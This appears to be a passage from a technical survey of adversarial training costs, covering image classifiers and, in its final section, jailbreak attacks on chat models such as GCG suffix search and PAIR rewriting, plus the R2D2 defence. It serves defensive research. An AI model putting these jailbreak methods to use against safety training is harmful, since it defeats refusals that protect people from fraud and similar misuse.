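Adding early stopping cut the wide network's training time to 4.1 hours and raised its robust accuracy to 53.6%. However, Gupta and colleagues used the loss on clean test images to choose the stopping point, so this accuracy may be slightly too high.

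In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) attack only some of the training images. Every four epochs, they randomly alter each image, either by changing each pixel by up to 60 brightness levels or by drawing a few lines across the image, and select the images whose predicted class changes. These make up about 30% to 40% of the data. They attack the selected images in every third iteration and train on clean images in the other two.

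This cut the training time on CIFAR-10 from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and lowered robust accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5%. Both scores are far above the other CIFAR-10 results, partly because the limit was only 4/255, but Gupta and Narayan also do not clearly state which attack they tested with. They call their training attack FGSM, yet write that such training takes eight or nine times as long as ordinary training, which would fit an attack of seven or eight steps better than FGSM's single step. The relative saving is more informative than the accuracy. When they applied the filter to free training on ImageNet, time fell by only 17%, as expected, because the attacks in free training already add almost no computation.

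### Penalising curvature instead of attacking

If the loss were exactly linear around each image, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin and colleagues train the network to come close to this condition. They measure how far the loss departs from a straight line within the permitted set:

$$
\gamma(\varepsilon;x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\,\big| .
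$$

For any permitted perturbation, the loss is then at most

$$
\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ \ell(x)+|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon;x).
$$

Suppose one pixel can change by an amount δ of up to 0.1, and the loss is 0.3 + 2δ + 10δ². The slope can add 0.2 and the curvature 0.1, so the worst loss is 0.6.

Reducing the ordinary loss and γ together is enough, because losses are never negative. If a linear loss rises by 0.2 in one direction, it falls by 0.2 in the opposite direction, so it must start at 0.2 or more. A low and almost linear loss therefore cannot be steep. In general, the worst loss is at most 2(ℓ(*x*) + γ), which is 0.8 in this example.

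This is a specialised algorithm because it replaces the training objective. It still has an inner maximisation, because finding γ takes several gradient steps. The M steps require roughly MT, and computing the gradient at the original image and updating the weights through the penalty add about 3T. The penalty contains a gradient, which the program has to differentiate again. A ReLU has no useful second derivative, so Qin and colleagues replace it with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape.

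The method is therefore slower than PGD training with the same number of steps, and saves time only if it needs fewer. Qin and colleagues report that it trained five times as fast as PGD training on ImageNet. With two steps it would need about 5T, so PGD training would have to use about 24 steps to take five times as long. Compared with PGD-7, which needs 8T, the method would save less than half the computation, and single-step training needs less than either. Qin and colleagues also report state-of-the-art accuracy for 2019 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and that the network lost accuracy more slowly than PGD-trained networks as the attack grew stronger.

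PGD training makes networks more linear even without a penalty. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), ImageNet networks trained with PGD departed from linearity about a hundredth as much as an ordinary network. A penalty on the size of the gradient had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the link between linearity and robustness, but give no reason to expect the penalty to do better than the attack.

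### A saddle-point dynamical system

PGD training solves the inner problem from scratch for every batch. SSDS, a method by Esfandiari and colleagues, stores a perturbation for each image and improves it by one step each epoch while the weights change. The perturbations and weights move together towards a saddle point, where neither the attacker nor the developer can gain by a small change.

Instead of clipping the perturbation *u*, SSDS gives each image a price *v* for exceeding the limit. In simplified form, with step size α and scaling constant *C*, the updates are

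$$
u\leftarrow u+\alpha\big(\nabla_u\ell-C\,v\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\big),\qquad
v\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ v+\alpha(\lVert u\rVert_\infty-\varepsilon)\big).
$$

If a perturbation exceeds the limit, *v* rises and pulls it back. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that the method converges to the robust solution if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation. They acknowledge that neural networks do not meet these conditions.

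SSDS needs one pass per batch for the weights and one for the perturbations, or 2T. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, an epoch took 291 seconds, less than a quarter of the 1,269 seconds for PGD-7. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.9% for SSDS and 44.9% for PGD-7. Single-step FGSM training was about as fast as SSDS, at 295 seconds per epoch, and reached 45.2% with a random start and the DAWNBench techniques.

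The comparison per epoch may also make SSDS look faster than it is. With a smaller network, its perturbations and training took about 300 epochs to settle. If the wide network also needed that many epochs, training would take about 24 hours, which is enough time for roughly 69 epochs of PGD-7.

The 45.9% warrants caution because stronger attacks might lower it. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, the SSDS network scored 81.2%, almost as much as its 82.9% on clean images, while the networks trained with PGD-7 and free training scored about 54%. Such a small drop under a single-step attack also occurs in catastrophic overfitting, although the SSDS network's accuracy under multi-step attacks did not collapse. Under 20-step PGD, SSDS was less accurate than PGD-7 on CIFAR-100 (19.0% against 22.6%) but more accurate on the house-number images of SVHN (61.4% against 47.9%).

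The Lagrange multipliers would be most useful with complicated limits, such as overlapping ellipsoids, where moving a perturbation back into the permitted set is itself an optimisation problem. Esfandiari and colleagues' comparisons used a limit on each pixel, which is trivial to enforce by clipping. A simpler version without the multipliers scored 44.3%, about 1.6 percentage points less than the version with them.

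### Learned optimisers

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, try to make each attack step more effective. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. They first showed on MNIST that choosing the step size by trial at each step produced a more robust network. That search was too slow for regular use, so they trained a small recurrent network to choose the pixel changes instead.

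For each pixel, this optimiser takes the current gradient and ten numbers summarising the earlier steps, and returns the next change. All pixels share 120 weights, so the optimiser is small enough to train alongside the classifier. The classifier learns to reduce the loss after ten steps, while the optimiser learns to increase the loss, with more weight on the later steps.

On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a 16-layer network, an epoch with the optimiser took 269 seconds on four 1080Ti cards, 2.2 times as long as with PGD-10. The lowest accuracy under five attacks rose from 40.8% to 42.9%. On a wide residual network it rose less, from 45.1% to 46.0%. With the TRADES loss, the optimiser took 2.34 times as long as PGD and added 1 to 1.5 points on the two networks.

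If PGD-10 takes 11T, the learned optimiser takes about 24T, enough time for 23 steps of PGD. Xiong and Hsieh did not train with 23-step PGD, so some of the gain might come from the extra computation alone. The optimiser raised the loss much faster than PGD in the first few steps, which suggests using it with fewer steps. At the same relative overhead, it would have to match ten PGD steps in about four of its own to break even.

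### Reported times and accuracies

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or very close to it, except in the last two rows. The times were measured with hardware and software from 2019 to 2023 and are now dated, so the ratios within each study are a better guide.

| Study | Method | Computation per batch | Hardware | Time | Test attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
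| *Fast is better than free* | One step, random start | 2T | – | 12 min | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 46.1 |
| | Free, 8 replays | 8T, an eighth of the epochs | – | 21 min | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 46.2 |
| | PGD-7 | 8T | – | 69 min | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 50.7 |
| *Adversarial Training for Free!* | Free, 8 replays | 8T, an eighth of the epochs | – | 785 min | PGD-20 | 46.8 |
| | PGD-7 | 8T | Titan X | 5,418 min | PGD-20 | 45.8 |
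| Gupta and colleagues | Delayed PGD-10 | about 5.5T on average | 2 V100s | 7.8 h | PGD-10 | 49.7 |
| | PGD-10 | 11T | 2 V100s | 14.7 h | PGD-10 | 48.5 |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | SSDS | 2T | Titan X | 291 s per epoch | PGD-20 | 45.9 |
| | PGD-7 | 8T | Titan X | 1,269 s per epoch | PGD-20 | 44.9 |
| Xiong and Hsieh | Learned optimiser | about 24T, from its running time | 4 1080Tis | 269 s per epoch | Worst of five | 42.9 |
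| | PGD-10 | 11T | 4 1080Tis | 122 s per epoch | Worst of five | 40.8 |
| Gupta and Narayan | Attacks on part of the data | unclear | 4 V100s | 25.1 h | Unclear, 4/255 | 85.5 |
| | Attacks on all the data | unclear | 4 V100s | 49.7 h | Unclear, 4/255 | 86.1 |

Rows from different studies are not comparable because the networks, schedules and test attacks differ. Some accuracy comparisons within a study are also weak. Esfandiari and colleagues appear to have taken some scores for rival methods from earlier papers, since their figures for free training match those of Shafahi and colleagues to two decimal places. None of the studies in the table tested with AutoAttack, which would probably lower most of the scores.

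The three results for PGD-7 range from 44.9% to 50.7%, and the highest was measured against the strongest of the three test attacks. A better training schedule can therefore raise robust accuracy by more than the one or two points that separate most of these methods from their own PGD baselines.

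## ImageNet and web-scale image data

An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, 49 times the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. Adversarial training still works at this size, but each pass takes much longer, so researchers have had to use large clusters of graphics cards or fewer attack steps. Few specialised algorithms have been scaled to ImageNet, and IBP-based training has mostly been limited to the smaller TinyImageNet. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks have been scaled to ImageNet, but they protect against different perturbations from those used in most adversarial training.

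### Single-step training and label leaking

In an early attempt, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines. Each machine handled a batch of 32 images as follows:

1. Choose 16 images and draw a random limit ε for each, up to 16/255.
2. Find the class that the network considers least likely for each of the 16, and take one gradient step of size ε towards it.
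3. Replace those images with the altered versions and leave the other 16 clean.
4. Update the weights, with 0.3 times as much weight on an altered image as on a clean one.

The perturbation limit ε had to vary because networks trained at a single value were robust only at that value. Training took about 150,000 updates, or 187 epochs. Since only half the images needed an attack, each batch took about 1.5T.

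Adversarial training raised accuracy under a single-step attack at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. But when Kurakin and colleagues attacked in many small steps, the network scored only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinarily trained network. Training on multi-step attacks didn't help, and they suggested that benefiting from it might require a much larger network.

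When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They believe the network learned to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not use the correct label or took several steps. The backdoor explanation of catastrophic overfitting describes a similar shortcut.

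### Thirty attack steps on 128 graphics cards

In 2018, many researchers still considered multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet impractical. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) roughly estimates that it would take more than 1,500 days on one graphics card. Large clusters made such training possible. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that training with 30 attack steps on 128 V100 cards took about 38 hours for a 101-layer residual network (ResNet-101) and 52 hours for ResNet-152. That is about 4,900 and 6,700 card-hours, respectively. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), whose method also searches for a suitable ε for each image, reports 94 hours for ResNet-152 on 128 cards.

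In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) used this kind of training to find out which parts of the recipe matter. They trained ResNet-152 for 110 epochs with 30 attack steps and a limit of 16/255. By the (M + 1)T rule, this takes about 4.4 billion image passes, 38 times as many as a conventional 90-epoch run without attacks. They tested the network with 2,000-step PGD. Their attacks were targeted, meaning that each tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class, selected at random. This is harder than causing any mistake, so the network's scores would be lower under an untargeted attack.

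They first trained on clean and adversarial images together, as Kurakin and colleagues had, and the network scored 20.9%. Training on adversarial images alone raised the score to 39.2%. They attributed much of the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over each batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither. With separate statistics for the two kinds of image, the network scored 38.3% even when trained on both. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales each image separately, gave 39.0%.

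Training the network only on adversarial images lowered its accuracy on clean images to 62.3%, from 78.9% with ordinary training. The version with group normalisation, which was also trained on clean images, reached 67.5%.

When batches contained only adversarial images, reducing the number of attack steps used in training from 30 to five lowered robust accuracy by just 3.3 points and cut the computation per batch from 31T to 6T. The same change left the network with almost no robustness when it was trained on batches of mixed clean and adversarial images with ordinary batch normalisation.

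Increasing network depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers.

### The failed claim for adversarial logit pairing

One prominent comparison from this period favoured a specialised objective over adversarial training, and further tests reversed the result. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed to make a network give similar logits, the raw scores for each class, to a clean image *x* and its adversarial version *x̃*. Their method adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss *J*:

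$$
J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde x_i)\big).
$$

Here *f* gives the logits, *L* measures the difference between two sets of logits, *m* is the number of pairs in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary label gives the network only the class that both images belong to, so the penalty is meant to add the information that they are two versions of one image.

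Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in about six days, using 53 P100 GPUs. Under targeted attacks at 16/255, logit pairing gave 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on mixed batches. The strongest attacks they tested used no more than ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. The loss around an image was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps to find a damaging perturbation, but it usually found one. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result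 but told Engstrom and colleagues that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

That left open whether the method or only the released network was at fault. Xie and Yuille trained a new ResNet-101 with settings close to the original ones. It scored 38.1% under a ten-step attack but 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack, so the problem was not limited to the released weights. A larger ResNet-152, which they trained with logit pairing and 30 attack steps, scored 23.0% under the 2,000-step attack. This was real robustness, but well below the 39.2% that the same network reached when trained only on adversarial images, without the logit-pairing penalty.

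The original comparison therefore had both a weak test and a weak baseline. The test stopped the attack before it had taken full effect, and adversarial training on mixed batches had performed far worse than it could have.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also examined two versions that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen clean images more similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both seemed to offer robustness for almost no extra computation, but Mosbach and colleagues found that they only made adversarial examples harder to find with gradient-based attacks. They judged that adversarial logit pairing may improve robustness, but by much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

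### Stronger recipes with one to three attack steps

Researchers now usually test ImageNet networks with untargeted AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones at 16/255, because a smaller limit makes attacks harder, while untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, raised robust accuracy mostly by changing the network and the training schedule. They used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes each one as a token, as a language model does with pieces of words. They replaced the layer that cuts up the image with a ConvStem, which consists of a few overlapping convolutions. They started from a network already trained on clean images and used heavy augmentation,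 which varies the training images by cropping, recolouring, erasing and blending them.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in per cent, as they added each change to the training scheme. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S are small versions with 22 to 29 million parameters:

| Training scheme | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | ViT-S | ViT-S with ConvStem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
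| Plus clean pre-training | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Plus heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Clean pre-training added between 4 and 10 points. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found that a CIFAR-10 network adapted poorly to adversarial images after converging on clean ones. The learning rate may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial images after the rate had dropped, whereas Singh and colleagues raised it again and trained on adversarial examples for at least 50 more epochs.

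More attack steps brought much smaller gains. In 50-epoch runs, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem scored 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two, although the second step increased computation from 2T to 3T. In 300-epoch runs, a third step raised the score from 49.5% to 50.2%. These small differences are uncertain because AutoAttack scores on ImageNet usually come from 5,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points.

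A 50-epoch run with two attack steps takes as much computation as 150 ordinary epochs. Xie and Yuille's 110 epochs with 30 attack steps are equivalent to 3,410 ordinary epochs, almost 23 times as much. This comparison excludes the clean pre-training that the shorter run needs, which developers can often avoid by downloading a pre-trained network.

A larger network, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, reached 54.4% after 50 epochs with two steps, compared with 53.5% for the previous best network, a ViT trained for 300 epochs. Singh and colleagues then trained their network for 250 epochs with three steps, which takes almost seven times as much computation as the 50-epoch run, and it reached 56.3%. Training for 250 epochs with two steps gave 56.1%, which rose to 57.3% when the network was tested on images of 256 × 256 pixels, even though larger images give the attacker more pixels to change.

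After another 25 epochs of training at a larger limit of 8/255, the same ConvNeXt-B network scored 33.2% at that limit, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier network.

### AdvXL and a billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, extended adversarial training from about a million images to more than a billion. Their framework, AdvXL, uses weak attacks on small images for most of the run and stronger attacks on full-sized images only near the end. The default schedule has two stages:

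1. Train on images of 112 × 112 pixels with one attack step, for the equivalent of 200 ImageNet epochs.
2. Continue for a much shorter period on images of 224 × 224 pixels with three attack steps.

A 112-pixel image has a quarter as many patches as a 224-pixel one, so a ViT needs about a quarter of the computation to process it. If T is the computation for a full-sized batch, a batch takes about 0.5T in the first stage and 4T in the second.

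Wang and colleagues tested these savings on a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, using 20-step PGD. Pre-training on 112-pixel images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much computation, but robust accuracy was only 46.5%. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one did not improve the final score. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

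Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder, a network that turns a caption into a list of numbers. The text encoder was trained earlier and stays fixed, so training updates only the image network. The image network learns to turn each picture into a list that matches its own caption's list better than those of the other captions in the batch. The attack changes only the picture, to make this match worse. To classify an ImageNet photograph, the image network's list for it is compared with the text encoder's lists for the names of the 1,000 classes.

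The table shows how accuracy changed as Wang and colleagues increased the size of the network, the dataset and the number of images processed. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger than ViT-B. All of the runs end with full-sized ImageNet images, and accuracy is in per cent:

| Network | Training data | Images in first stage | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
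| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
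| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, the same change added 2.2 points. More varied data also helped without a larger model. When Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet, keeping the number of images processed the same, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points with no extra computation.

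The largest AdvXL network that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion samples of 84 × 84 pixels, drawn from a collection of 1.3 billion images, then briefly on larger images. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, a record at the time. The previous best network, a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet, had scored 59.6% under attack, so AdvXL gained 11.4 points with about 12 times the computation.

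They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. The (M + 1)T rule suggests a factor closer to nine, which is still enough to make an otherwise infeasible run possible. Even with these savings, they estimate that a run of this size takes on the order of thousands of days on a single processor.

AdvXL also used far more images, a larger network and captions, so the gain does not measure what adversarial training alone can add. All three improve clean accuracy as well, which was five points higher for AdvXL than for Swin-L.

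### Scaling with and without adversarial training

The largest AdvXL run in the table used 77 times as much computation as the smallest, and its robust accuracy was 15.7 points higher, a gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. This is only a rough average, because network size, data and training length all changed together.

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues showed that robust accuracy depends heavily on how the computation is divided. They used scaling laws to choose a network of 79 million parameters for the computing budget of the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about one point more than the larger one. Their largest run raised the record to 73.71%. A network trained only on synthetic images also beat the old record, with 71.7%, so a shortage of real photographs need not prevent this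 kind of scaling.

Training on ImageNet did not necessarily require more computation than training on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations for their largest run, but they appear to count only forward passes. Including backward passes would roughly triple the total to about 2 × 10²¹, which is the same order of magnitude as the more than 10²¹ operations in Bartoldson and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 run.

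All these networks met adversarial examples during training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied what happens when developers simply add data. They tested 36 vision models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not use gradients and had no limit on the size of the change. They included patterned masks over the picture, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. The average share of correctly classified images that an attack turned into errors followed

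$$
\text{attack success (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).
$$

By this formula, attacks succeed about 36% of the time at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion, so about 18,000 times as much data prevents roughly a third of the successful attacks. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to have more parameters, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points.

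Data quality also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. It was trained without labels on a carefully selected collection of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it.

These attacks are much weaker than PGD, so a model that still fails on 10% to 30% of blurred or masked pictures is unlikely to withstand PGD. Because Zimmerli and colleagues did not test this directly, their results are indirect evidence that more data cannot replace adversarial training.

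They also retrained three ResNet-50 networks on masked images. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not masks with new colours.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from the vote over noisy copies of an image. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies receives the winning class, and *p* is more than half, the answer cannot change within a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of

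$$
R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).
$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share *p* of the area below it. For *p* = 84.1% it equals 1, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5.

The formula comes from the worst boundary the network could have. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. The share of copies on the right side falls fastest if the boundary between the classes is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If 84.1% of the copies are on the right side of a flat boundary, the centre of the cloud is one standard deviation, or 0.5, from the boundary. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies are on the wrong side. Any other boundary that leaves 84.1% of the copies on the right side requires at least as large a move.

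The developer trains the network to classify images with added noise, without running an attack. Each batch takes about T, the same as in ordinary training. An existing training routine can do this unchanged, so only the prediction step is specialised.

Prediction takes far more computation because the developer can't check every possible noisy copy and has to estimate *p* from a sample. The developer then uses a cautious lower limit for *p*, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same answer, *p* could be as low as 99.31% at a confidence level of 99.9%, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius rises to 3.81σ.

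Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies of each image when they applied randomized smoothing to ImageNet in 2019. Certifying one image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about 64 days and five billion forward passes. Adversarially training the network for 90 epochs with seven attack steps would take less computation, equivalent to about 2.8 billion forward passes if each backward pass is counted as roughly two forward passes.

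Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images they tested at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2, using the best noise level for each radius. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised the figure at a radius of 0.5 to 71%. They used an existing image generator to remove the noise from each copy, then classified the result with an existing network. Neither needed further training, but every noisy copy had to pass through both, so the method moves even more of the computation from training to prediction.

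### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network with Lipschitz constant *L* cannot change its outputs by more than *L* times the distance that the input moves. This gives a guarantee from a single forward pass. If the input moves by a distance *r*, the gap between two class scores can change by at most √2·*Lr*, so the prediction cannot change within

$$
r=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.
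$$

With *L* = 1 and top scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the guaranteed radius is 0.57. This guarantee is deterministic and needs no noisy copies, unlike the one from randomised smoothing.

A useful value of *L* is hard to find. A simple upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the bound is 58, and the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.01. Developers therefore restrict the layers to stretch distances very little or not at all. This requires some extra calculation on the weights in every training step, but no attack and no repeated passes through the network. The restriction also prevents a layer from amplifying small details, even when they would help to distinguish two classes.

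Residual networks pose a further problem because each block adds its input to its output. In the worst case both change in the same direction, so the simple bound can grow with every block. Kai Hu, Andy Zou and colleagues designed a residual block with a tighter bound and scaled the approach to ImageNet in 2023. They certified about 35% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Smoothing had reached 71% at a larger radius, but their method certifies each prediction almost as quickly as an ordinary network makes one.

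### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits

Smoothing and AdvXL both have a headline accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, but the limits on the attacker are very different. AdvXL's limit of 4/255 applies to each pixel value separately, while smoothing's limit of 0.5 applies to the straight-line distance, which is computed from the sum of the squares of all the changes.

If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 input values by the same amount *a*, the straight-line distance is *a* × √150,528, or 388*a*. A guarantee with a radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes to all the values only up to

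$$
a=\frac{0.5}{388}\approx0.0013\approx\frac{0.33}{255}.
$$

This is about a twelfth of the 4/255 that AdvXL allows. A change of 4/255 to every value has a length of about 6.1, much larger than the radii at which smoothing certifies many ImageNet images.

Smoothing, in turn, covers some attacks that AdvXL's limit forbids. For example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half of its full range, or 127.5/255. Neither threat model contains the other, so robustness under one does not imply robustness under the other.

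The table shows the converted limits, together with the computation each method needs:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Original limit | Equal change to all values | Training | One prediction at the stated accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 71.0, empirical | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4/255 | Two to three attack steps per batch | One pass |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 49, certified | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.33/255 | About T per batch | 100,000 passes |
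| Smoothing with a denoiser, 2022 | 71, certified | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.33/255 | None beyond existing networks | Many passes through two networks |
| Lipschitz network, 2023 | About 35, certified | ℓ2, 0.14 | 0.09/255 | T plus calculations on the weights | One pass |

A fairer comparison would test every network against the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues partly allow this, because they also attacked ViT-g with an ℓ2 limit of 2. It scored 70.4%, although it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B scored 49.4% in the same test. Cohen and colleagues had certified 19% accuracy at that radius, with a much smaller network and far less training data.

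ViT-g's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at radius 0.5 should lie between 70.4%, its accuracy at radius 2, and 83.9%, its clean accuracy, because every perturbation within the smaller radius is also within the larger one. Smoothing certifies 71% accuracy at radius 0.5. ViT-g probably classifies more images correctly than the smoothed classifier under known attacks, but only the smoothed classifier's accuracy is certified.

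## Language models: adversarial training against representation-based defences

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, and one backward pass gives the direction that raises the loss. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and cannot make such small changes. Finding a good swap takes many passes through a large model, which means the attack takes up an even larger share of the training computation than it does for images. Some researchers have reduced this computation by perturbing the numbers that the model computes from the text. Others leave out the attack and train the model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content.

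### Why attacks on text take so much computation

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Like empirical robust accuracy, this rate depends on which attacks they try.

Some automated attacks reword the whole request, often with the help of a second language model. Others add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, uses the gradient to make a shortlist of single-token swaps. The gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing a whole token, so GCG then runs the model on the candidates, keeps the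 best one and repeats the process.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for five GCG steps. That is 513 forward passes per step, compared with one for PGD, so a 500-step GCG attack would take about 256,000 forward passes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card to attack one request to a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, making 4,000 adversarial prompts would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes adversarial training as often impractical for language models because of the computation required.

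### R2D2: adversarial training on text

Mazeika and colleagues made training on GCG attacks affordable by reusing earlier attacks, an idea they took from free adversarial training for images. Their method, R2D2, works as follows:

1. Set up a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, each paired with the start of a harmful answer.
2. Before each update, draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
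3. Update the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Include ordinary conversations in the loss to keep the model useful.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100 cards, or 128 GPU-hours. The GCG attack succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They suggest that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

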